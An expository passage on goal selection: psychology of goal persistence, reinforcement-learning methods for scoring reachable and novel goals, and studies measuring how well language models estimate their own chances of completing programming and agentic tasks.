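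Holton and colleagues propose three benefits that could make such stubbornness worthwhile outside the laboratory. One is that it saves mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes and restaurants for the rest of the day. They can also ask a housemate to buy the pasta, which makes the plan harder to change. But the effort of switching tasks can't fully explain people's behaviour, because they readily change how they pursue a goal while refusing to reconsider the goal itself. If the usual shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another one even when it would be easier to cook something else.

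A firm goal may also protect people from temptation. People who decide in the morning to have a healthy dinner may prefer a takeaway when they walk past one in the evening, and a firm goal could help them keep to their decision. In one study, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise the word for a related temptation, such as basketball. This evidence is indirect, since people who are slower to recognise the word may not be better at resisting the temptation. The protection helps only if the earlier decision was better. Someone who learns in the afternoon that a guest can't eat pasta should reconsider making lasagne, and Holton and colleagues warn that too much filtering may block important information.

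Goals may also motivate people when the underlying reasons are too abstract to guide each action. People may play football for exercise and company, but during the match they try to score. A child can become absorbed in building a tower of blocks, learn something from it and then happily knock it down. This motivation can also keep people pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving its original purpose, as when someone who plays football for their health finishes a match despite an injury.

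Evidence on wellbeing also counts against stubbornness as a general policy. A meta-analysis cited by Holton and colleagues found that people who are better at letting go of goals tend to have less stress and fewer negative feelings. But among people at risk of depression, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression makes people give up goals too readily.

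## How agents learn which goals are reachable and worth pursuing

The rover had a table of its chances of success, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to learn from its own attempts what it can reach. "Feasible" here means reachable with some probability, which the agent estimates from experience.

### Learning how reachable each state is

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the goal-conditioned version, it learns a single policy that takes its current state and a goal as inputs, so a robot can use the same policy to go to the kitchen or the hall. The simplest setup gives the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that.

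Alongside the policy, the agent learns a value function V(s, g), which predicts the reward it will get if it pursues goal g from state s. Later rewards count for less, so

V(s, g) = E[γᵗ]

where t is the number of steps the agent takes to reach g, γ is slightly below 1, and a run that never reaches g counts as 0. This value is a reachability estimate. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the agent always reaches in 10 steps has a value of 0.90, and one that it always reaches in 100 steps has a value of 0.37. If it reaches a goal in 10 steps half the time and otherwise never gets there, the value is 0.45, the same as for a certain goal 79 steps away. The number alone doesn't tell the agent whether a goal is risky or just distant.

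Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, which would leave the agent with little to learn from. Hindsight experience replay addresses this problem by changing the goal afterwards. If a robot aimed for the kitchen and ended up in the hall, it stores the attempt as a successful trip to the hall. The agent also needs examples of failure, so training often mixes in goals that the attempt didn't reach.

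### Goals that are new and within reach

An agent that hasn't explored doesn't know what there is to reach, so it has to set itself practice goals. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, score each candidate by multiplying its reachability by its novelty:

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) × 1/n(g)

Here n(g) is the number of times the agent has visited g. (In continuous spaces, where an agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, n(g) is the number of stored states close to g.)

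Their example is an agent that starts each episode in one of two rooms with no way between them. It seldom starts in the second room, so the tiles there are the least visited. Suppose it is now in the first room:

| Tile | Reachability | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tile it is standing on | 1 | 500 | 0.002 |
| A corner of the same room, 20 steps away | 0.82 | 10 | 0.082 |
| A tile in the second room | 0 | 1 | 0 |

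SUN chooses the corner because it considers both novelty and reachability. An agent that considered only novelty would choose the second room and walk into a wall, while one that considered only reachability would stay where it is.

An unreachable goal scores zero because every run fails to reach it and counts as 0, and multiplying the average of those runs by novelty still gives 0. The tile under the agent always has a positive score, so SUN never selects an unreachable goal as long as V is exact. A goal that the agent has a tiny chance of reaching gets a low but nonzero score.

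A high value also guarantees a good chance of arriving soon. For any number of steps n,

P(t ≤ n) ≥ V(s, g) − γⁿ⁺¹

This holds because runs that arrive within n steps add at most their total probability to V, and slower runs add at most γⁿ⁺¹. If V is 0.8 and γ is 0.99, the agent has at least a 44% chance of arriving within 100 steps and at least a 67% chance within 200.

SUN scores goals by the rover's "chance × value", with novelty as the value and a discount for time. Yang and colleagues prefer multiplying to adding because a sum needs a coefficient to put reachability and novelty on the same scale. As they acknowledge, multiplying still leaves a trade-off, which the discount now sets. With γ = 0.99, a goal with half as many visits can be up to 69 steps further away and still score as high. In short episodes, exact scores would therefore mostly rule out the unreachable goals and rank the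 rest by rarity.

### SUN against AdaGoal and DISCOVER

*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdaGoal, a method for choosing goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. For each goal g, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate D(g) of the number of steps needed to reach it and an upper bound E(g) on the error in that estimate. The agent pursues the goal with the largest E(g) among those with D(g) ≤ L, where L is a limit set by the user. If the agent is confident that a goal is easy or hopeless, E(g) is small, so the agent does not pursue it.

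In one test, the agent had only a 0.001 probability of entering the second room of a 52-state grid. AdaGoal learned to ignore that room and practised on the far edge of the first. Tarbouriech and colleagues proved that, in small enough worlds, the method needs close to the fewest possible steps to learn every goal within the limit. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to its starting point. Without this reset, exploration can take exponentially longer because the agent may get stuck.

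For larger problems, they train several value functions and use the disagreement between them, σ, in place of E(g). This version has no distance limit. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, also train several value functions, but add their average μ to the disagreement. In the forms that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent selects the goal with the highest score, where s₀ is the starting state:

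- SUN: V(s, g) / n(g)
- AdaGoal: σ(s₀, g)
- DISCOVER: μ(s₀, g) + β σ(s₀, g)

The tests covered 14 environments, with 20 runs in each. They included new grid worlds with isolated rooms, a trap and a narrow passage, as well as standard tasks such as landing a spacecraft, steering a four-legged robot through a maze and pushing a cube. The agents had no task to complete. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the space each agent visited and how evenly it spread its visits, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are typical scores over the whole of training in 13 of the environments:

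| Method | Coverage | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

In the same environment, a SUN run had an 88% chance of covering more than an AdaGoal run and an 85% chance of covering more than a DISCOVER run. On the hardest maze, average coverage was 0.32 for SUN, 0.25 for DISCOVER and 0.19 for AdaGoal. But a different method had the best average in 4 of the 26 comparisons. In the pendulum task, for example, random actions gave the most even visits, because an agent can reach the pendulum's rare positions only by swinging repeatedly through the common ones.

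AdaGoal tended to pick goals that were too far away or unreachable, while DISCOVER tended to pick goals close to the start, possibly because β was badly scaled. In the two grid worlds where the researchers knew exactly which goals were reachable, SUN's reachability factor made it pick unreachable goals about an eighth as often as novelty alone did.

The comparison covers only exploration for its own sake. AdaGoal no longer had the distance limit that made it ignore the second room, and DISCOVER lacked a term that directs it towards a given target. The results therefore don't show which method would reach a particular target soonest.

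### When a goal's value falls

AdaGoal and DISCOVER choose a goal at the start of an episode and keep it until they reach it or the episode ends. SUN drops its goal and chooses again if

V(current state, g) < V(state where the agent chose g, g)

When actions are deterministic and V is exact, the goal's value never falls as the agent pursues it, because each step towards the goal multiplies that value by 1/γ. So if actions are deterministic, a fall means that the estimate was wrong. If actions are nondeterministic, the value rises only on average, and a fall may be bad luck.

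The agent drops a goal if its value falls below what it was when the agent chose it, so the agent can tolerate small setbacks after some progress. Suppose it picks a goal 10 steps down a corridor, with a value of 0.904. If it immediately slips back one step, the value falls to 0.895 and it drops the goal, even though the goal is hardly any worse than before. If it takes five good steps and then slips back one, the value is 0.941 and it carries on.

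A false alarm does little harm here because, as with Cariani's check, it only reopens the decision. SUN draws a new sample of candidates from its memory and can choose the same goal again if that goal is in the sample. If not, another rarely visited tile will usually do as well. The rule would suit the rover less, because a site that has taken preparation may have no close substitute. The rule also misses better options that appear along the way, and an agent that stays in one place, pushing against a wall, won't notice any fall.

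The benchmark with random movements has a room that the agent can enter but not leave. On three tiles above one entrance, half of all moves go in a random direction, so the agent can enter by accident. Any goal outside is then unreachable. An agent using SUN switches to a goal inside the room, while one that keeps its goal for the whole episode continues to pursue the unreachable goal. The evenness scores were 0.977 with SUN's rule, 0.975 when the agent compared goals at every step, and 0.969 when it kept each goal for the episode. Coverage across the 13 environments differed more, at 0.860, 0.835 and 0.825 respectively. The version that kept each goal for the episode still beat AdaGoal and DISCOVER, so SUN's advantage comes partly from the score it uses to choose goals.

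In this test, the fall that matters is a real loss, because the trapped agent can't get out. The results show that the rule detects such losses, but they don't show how often it discards good goals after harmless bad luck. Persistence can also help. In a small maze where most goals were close, keeping each goal for the whole episode gave the best coverage.

### Difficulty, learning progress and noise

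An agent can also practise goals of intermediate difficulty, since it learns little from goals it always or never reaches. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that DISCOVER worked best when the agent achieved about half of the goals it selected.

An agent can have a 50% chance of success at something it will never get better at, such as calling a coin toss. Agents that seek novelty or surprise face a worse version of this problem. A television showing static produces a new and unpredictable picture at every moment, so an agent rewarded for surprise could watch it forever. Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal rules this out, because the agent can't act to bring about a particular pattern of static. SUN is also partly protected, because any given pattern has a reachability close to zero. This protection depends on an accurate value function, and Yang and colleagues concede that visit counts become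 useless for camera images, because almost every image is unique.

Learning progress deals with the coin more directly. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as the increase in an agent's chance of success after it practises a goal. Nobody can observe future improvement, so they use recent change as a stand-in:

progress(g) = |current chance of success − earlier chance of success|

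The absolute value of the change in the agent's chance of success also identifies goals that it is forgetting how to achieve. If its chance of success at a task has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.3. The coin task's true score is 0 because the agent's chance of success stays at 0.5.

The measurement can reintroduce noise. If an agent compares its last 20 coin tosses with the 20 before, the share of heads will differ by about 0.13 on average, although nothing has changed. With 500 tosses in each group, the difference shrinks to about 0.025. Reliable scores therefore take many attempts per goal, which is impractical when there are thousands of goals.

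Gaven and colleagues reduce the number of attempts needed by having the agent generalise between goals. Their agent is a language model that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. A separately trained copy of the model takes a description of each goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. Goals with similar meanings get similar predictions, so practising one updates the estimates for the others. The agent compares the current predictions with those from an older version of the predictor, and more often practises the goals whose predictions differ most. The agent learned to achieve every goal in Little-Zoo, while earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups.

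These measures all capture how well the agent does immediately, but some agents can adapt to a task over several attempts. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) measures difficulty after the agent has adapted, so a goal that looks too hard at first can still count as suitable. The paper suggests measuring learning progress in the same way, but leaves this to future work. Such methods are hard to compare because, as Åström notes in *Autonomous Learning with Goals*, results vary widely between runs.

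### Rejecting targets that cannot exist

SUN selects its goals from states it has already visited, so every goal is a real state. Other planners use a generative model to imagine new targets, but the model sometimes generates a state that the agent can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a game in which an agent crosses fields of lava to collect a sword and a shield, and needs both to defeat a monster. The agent can't put down either item once it has picked it up.

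Some imagined targets can't be reached from any state, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. For example, once it has picked up the sword, it can't return to a state in which it has neither item.

A planner that doesn't check for this can badly overrate a target. In slightly simplified form, the worth of a target is

reward collected on the way + γᵗ × value of the state where the agent ends up

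where t is the number of steps until the agent arrives or gives up. If the target is impossible, the agent ends up somewhere else, but the planner uses the value of the imagined state. An imagined short cut to the monster can then look better than any real path.

Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that learns how many steps the agent takes to reach each target. After every move, it adjusts its estimate for the old state towards one more than its estimate for the new state. The count is zero on arrival and infinite if the episode ends without success, so estimates for an impossible target keep growing. The evaluator learns a histogram of arrival times rather than only an average, so the planner can calculate the chance of arriving within any number of steps and reject a target if that chance is close to zero. Unlike SUN's single value, the histogram distinguishes risky targets from distant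 ones.

The evaluator's training data must include impossible targets. Hindsight experience replay uses only states that the agent reached, so an evaluator trained only on those states could easily accept an impossible target. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train it on targets that the generator produces and on states from other episodes. They report significantly fewer delusional plans and better performance for several kinds of planner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the method and compares the evaluator to a firewall.

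Their formal definition counts a target as feasible if the probability of reaching it is above zero, so even very unlikely targets pass, as they do under the belief-based filter. But the histogram also contains that probability, and a planner could weigh it against the target's value.

### Counting what happens on the way

Reaching a subgoal is useful only if the route there isn't too costly. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods train an agent to reach subgoals without regard to the rewards of its main task. They propose training it to maximise

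reward on the way + estimated value of the state where it stops + a bonus for attaining the subgoal

with later amounts discounted as usual.

They illustrate this with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the second room, but loses 1 for every step it takes in a field between the start and the hallway. If its subgoal is just to reach the hallway as quickly as possible, it learns to walk straight through the field. With a reward-respecting subtask, it learns to go around it.

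Sutton and colleagues then gave each learned route to a planner, which could use it as a single step. The planner worked out the value of the starting position much faster with the route around the field than without any subgoal. It was slower with the shortest route than without any subgoal, because a path through the field is rarely part of a good plan.

If the bonus is too large, the agent will cross the field to arrive sooner. Suppose a shortcut reduces an 11-step route to 7 steps but crosses three squares of the field. With a bonus of 1, arriving earlier is worth only about 0.04, far less than the penalty of nearly 3. With a bonus of 100, it is worth about 3.7, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent takes the shortcut. In the experiment, an agent with a bonus of 100 walked through the field.

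A larger test used four rooms, and each move went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting subtasks. Shortest-path subgoals came next, followed by eigenoptions, which are based on the layout of the rooms, and option-critic, which learns its own behaviours from the main reward. The subgoals helped the planner find a good plan sooner but didn't lead to a better one. A planner without subgoals started slowly and ended marginally ahead of all four methods, though the difference may not be meaningful.

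Option-critic came last among the four even though it uses the main task's rewards, so using those rewards is not enough by itself to do well. Sutton and colleagues attribute the result partly to poor learning in places the agent seldom visited.

With a plain subgoal, the rover would learn the quickest way to the outcrop, regardless of what it used up on the journey. A reward-respecting subgoal would subtract the 60 units of cost, so the rover would learn something close to net benefit from experience, without needing a table.

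### What a competent agent has already learned

An agent that can handle many goals may already have the information it needs to estimate its chances, even if nobody trained it to do so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out P with an error of at most

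√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals, and at most 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in two ways. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or alert an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice reveals which is more likely to succeed. Similar choices can reveal the probability itself. Suppose the robot will try its gripper 100 times, and its first move is a bet on whether the gripper will work more than k times. If the gripper works 70% of the time, a competent robot bets "yes" when k is low and switches to "no" when k is around 70.

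Someone who knows all these probabilities can calculate the chance that a policy reaches a goal. The theorem therefore implies that an agent competent at many goals contains the information needed to estimate whether a goal is reachable. It doesn't imply that the agent uses this information when it chooses goals, since it only shows that an outside observer can recover the probabilities.

The theorem also has gaps where an agent most needs to know its chances. It assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover environments with dead ends. Estimates of rare events can also be poor. If P is 0.001, the error bound for the agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could meet the standard without having learned that a certain manoeuvre wrecks it once in a thousand attempts. And if an agent is competent only at goals it can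 achieve with its next action, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from its choices.

### Learning what is worth having

Most of these methods learn which goals an agent can reach or learn from, not which goals it should want. SUN would send the rover to a site it had seldom visited, and an agent that seeks learning progress would choose the crater if it were getting better at descending into it. Neither choice depends on how valuable the sites are.

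DISCOVER's full rule closes part of this gap by favouring practice goals that lead towards a target g*, which the user supplies. It selects from the states that the agent has already reached, using the score

α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

In this formula, V is the average of the value functions, which give minus the expected number of steps to a goal, so nearby goals have higher values. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach but is still unsure about. The second favours goals that seem, or might be, close to the target. The agent raises α to make its goals easier when it misses too many of them, and lowers α when it succeeds too often.

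The sense of direction matters most when there are many possible goals. A maze that is 10 cells long in each dimension has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. In the experiments, methods with no sense of direction failed to learn mazes of more than three dimensions, while DISCOVER learned mazes of up to six. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of episodes DISCOVER needs depends on the distance to the target and not on the size of the space. But DISCOVER does not assess whether the target is worth reaching, so if someone gave the rover the ridge as its target, DISCOVER would direct the rover's practice towards the ridge regardless.

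The methods of Zhao and Sutton and their colleagues score a target by reward as well as reachability, but the designer has to define the reward. SUN could also include reward if the value of each site replaced novelty. This would reproduce the rover's "chance × value" column, discounted for time, but would still leave out the energy each trip uses.

For tasks with rewards, Yang and colleagues suggest using SUN to explore while a separate value function learns from the rewards SUN finds. This works well in a simulation, where attempts use few resources and the agent can start again. But the real rover would use 1,000 units on fifty failed descents into the crater, more than ten times what the crater is worth.

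## Whether language models can tell which tasks to take on

An agent that can't risk fifty failed attempts has to judge its chances before the first one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read a description of an unfamiliar task and try to estimate how likely they are to complete it. Researchers use this ability to test goal selection directly by offering a model a task, asking for its chance of success and penalizing failure. A model with good estimates could work out the net benefit of each attempt and decline any task where that benefit is negative.

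*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three such experiments, which used programming tasks and models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released in 2024 and 2025.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

A model's estimates of its chance of success can be wrong in two ways. They can be too high overall, and researchers measure this overconfidence as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. They can also fail to separate the tasks the model can do from those it can't. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

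A model that estimates a 99% chance of success on every task it can do and 98% on every task it can't has an AUROC of 1, even if it fails half the time and is therefore overconfident. A model that completes half its tasks and estimates a 50% chance of success on all of them isn't overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.5.

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They warned the models in the prompt that a later failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers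 switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task while estimating its chances, so the results may understate what reasoning models can do.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had models rank exam questions by how hard they expected to find them. GPT-4.1 put 73% of pairs in the right order and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which both people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results.

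### Nine contracts at even odds

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the contract. It learned the outcome only if it accepted.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that chose perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract.

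GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

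The models that improved became more selective without getting much better at telling good contracts from bad ones. If a model accepts a share *h* of the solvable tasks and a share *f* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

(h − f) / 2

A model that accepts every task makes no profit. Suppose it then declines the half with the lowest estimates, keeping 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones. It now makes $0.20 per contract, although its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. If the model couldn't tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, the shares it accepted of each (*h* and *f*) would fall equally and its profit would stay at zero. Sonnet 3.5's estimates already contained some useful information about which tasks it could do, but at first they were so high that it accepted nearly every task.

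The choice of tasks limits what this shows about self-knowledge. The experiment used only tasks that the original models had all solved or all failed, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general.

### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

A model that maximises its average profit should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. The models mostly accepted contracts only at a higher chance than that. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far, and found that a single cut-off in each group accounted for nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much more losses would have to count than gains for that cut-off to make sense. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, losing the next dollar must count four times as much as gaining one, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

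Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but chose badly because those estimates were too high. The consistent cut-offs are good evidence for the first claim. The paper also reports that every model's inferred utility rises with its earnings, but this is little further evidence, because the calculation gives that result for any cut-offs strictly between 0% and 100%.

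The high cut-offs may not reflect a dislike of losses either. They could come from the prompt's instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about, or from a model having learned to treat its own "80%" as an even chance. Whatever the reason, the models could compare a gain with a loss, and they would have earned more with better estimates.

### Estimates during a task

An agent also needs good estimates after it has started so that it can decide whether to give up. In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chances of success after each call.

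All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete. Their discrimination then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model made the estimates. Before the attempt, it could read the project's code but not run it, and afterwards it reviewed the finished solution.

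| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution didn't help any of the models discriminate, and may have made them slightly worse, though the sample is too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

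Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the attempt, while that of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models tended to rise. Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It fell on 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If Opus 4.5 had dropped its goal whenever its estimate fell, as SUN does, it would have abandoned almost every task, including those it went on to complete. Under the same rule, the Sonnet models would often have continued to the end, because their confidence rose even on many tasks they failed.

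### When models underestimate themselves

Newer models aren't always overconfident. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier software tasks and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) they would use. The net benefit of attempting a task depends on both.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
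|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Five of the six models underestimated their chances of success, and all six underestimated how many tokens they would need, Gemini by a factor of 31. Some of this underconfidence may have arisen because the prompt described the task but didn't mention that the models would have an interactive shell and could run tests.

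Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 points lower on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks than on these, but its average estimate was only about 13 points lower. This suggests that its estimates hardly respond to difficulty, though the two studies used different prompts and tools. Estimates tracked difficulty more closely within a single study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which asked three models for their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks. On the harder set, estimates fell nearly as much as success rates did, so overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. On the easier set, overconfidence was 13 points for GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

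Individual estimates could still be badly wrong. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Fradkin and Krishnan also used the estimates in a simulated auction. Each model's bid was the lowest payment at which it expected to break even:

bid = [token cost + 2(1 − p)] / p

where *p* is its estimated chance of success and 2 is the penalty, in dollars, for failing. The model got the task if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1. At GPT-5.2's average estimate, the penalty alone pushes the bid to about $1.16, which can never win. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task, when perfect knowledge of which tasks it could do would have earned it $0.385. It lost money by declining work it could have done, the opposite of GPT-4.1's mistake with the contracts.

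Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and had the highest reported profit, $0.303 per task. That profit is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty, because a model with Gemini's success rate that bid $0.15 on everything would earn less than $0.07 per task.

Giving each model a summary of its past results raised the average estimate across all six from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But average profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. A model's overall record helps it correct a general bias, but helps it little in deciding which of the next tasks to decline.

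Correcting a general bias can matter more when models compete, because an overconfident model takes work from better ones. In *Agora* (2026), models bid for tasks according to their estimated chances of success. Compared with a strong baseline, the auction lowered accuracy on four of five tests when the estimates were uncorrected, but raised it on all five, by between 0.2 and 8.7 percentage points, once they were corrected.

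### Tasks that can't be done

Some tasks are impossible, like the rover's ridge. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 such tasks for *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They had three models solve ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. A payment task might lose its only payment tool, for example. Human checkers examined 283 of the altered tasks and judged about 95% of them impossible.

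The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-5.5 continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Reasoning helped two Qwen models but made the largest one slightly worse, partly because it tended to suggest workarounds instead of stopping.

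Separating planning from execution helped much more. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned and another model carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a planner has to list what the task requires before execution starts. But a planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so a low rate is useful only if the planner still accepts the tasks it can do.

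Cheng and colleagues also report that models completed many of the impossible tasks, perhaps by using answers memorized in training. But the number of completions they list for each model equals the number of tasks on which it continued (223 for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B), so the figures don't show how many tasks the models completed.

In all these tasks, the agent lacked a tool it needed. Missing information is a different problem, because the agent may be able to ask for it or guess. Cheng and colleagues object to earlier work that removed details from instructions, because this can make a task harder without making it impossible.

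### Training a model to predict failure

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct using past results. Kaddour and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after an attempt, and the typical gap between estimated and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But a correction like this moves high and low estimates together, so it can't improve the model's ranking of tasks.

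Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve the ranking by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in simulated households, text adventures and online shops. At each step the model gave a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 that the attempt would succeed, and it received the reward

1 − (c − Y)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest estimates. If the true chance is 0.3, answering 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 0.9 earns only 0.43.

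Training raised AUROC on recorded attempts from 0.52 to 0.68 in the households, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shops. Some of the gain came from tracking how long the attempt had lasted. In the households and text adventures, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model. But when Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance.

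Hathidara also trained the model while it acted in the simulated households. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, and the model completed as many tasks as before. Most of the gain was in recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, which an agent needs to do when it chooses a goal. The model still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which would help it decide when to give up.

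### Choosing between tasks

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the tasks. Ezra and colleagues had models compare questions by difficulty, and the other studies had them judge one task at a time. None asked a model to choose between tasks that differed in value and in the resources they required, so the experiments leave out much of goal selection. If someone offered the rover each of its four sites separately, it should accept the crater, the outcrop and the gravel bed, because all three have a positive net benefit. We couldn't tell from its answers whether it would pick the gravel bed if it could visit only one site, or whether it would have thought of the gravel bed without the offer. The experiments also didn't offer models a less demanding near-equivalent of a task, such as a partial repair that would satisfy most users for a tenth of the work.

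The closest test, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), looks at cheaper ways of doing the same task. It compares eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. On software tasks that one version of GPT-5.6 solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Less reasoning can also cost more. With reasoning turned off, another version of GPT-5.6 took so many extra steps that it cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

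The models couldn't reliably choose a good setting from the task description. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a check showed that the attempt had failed. For every model and benchmark, this rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. The rule needs no advance estimate, but it does need a reliable check and a first attempt that uses few resources and does no lasting harm, so a rover that can make only one trip couldn't use it.
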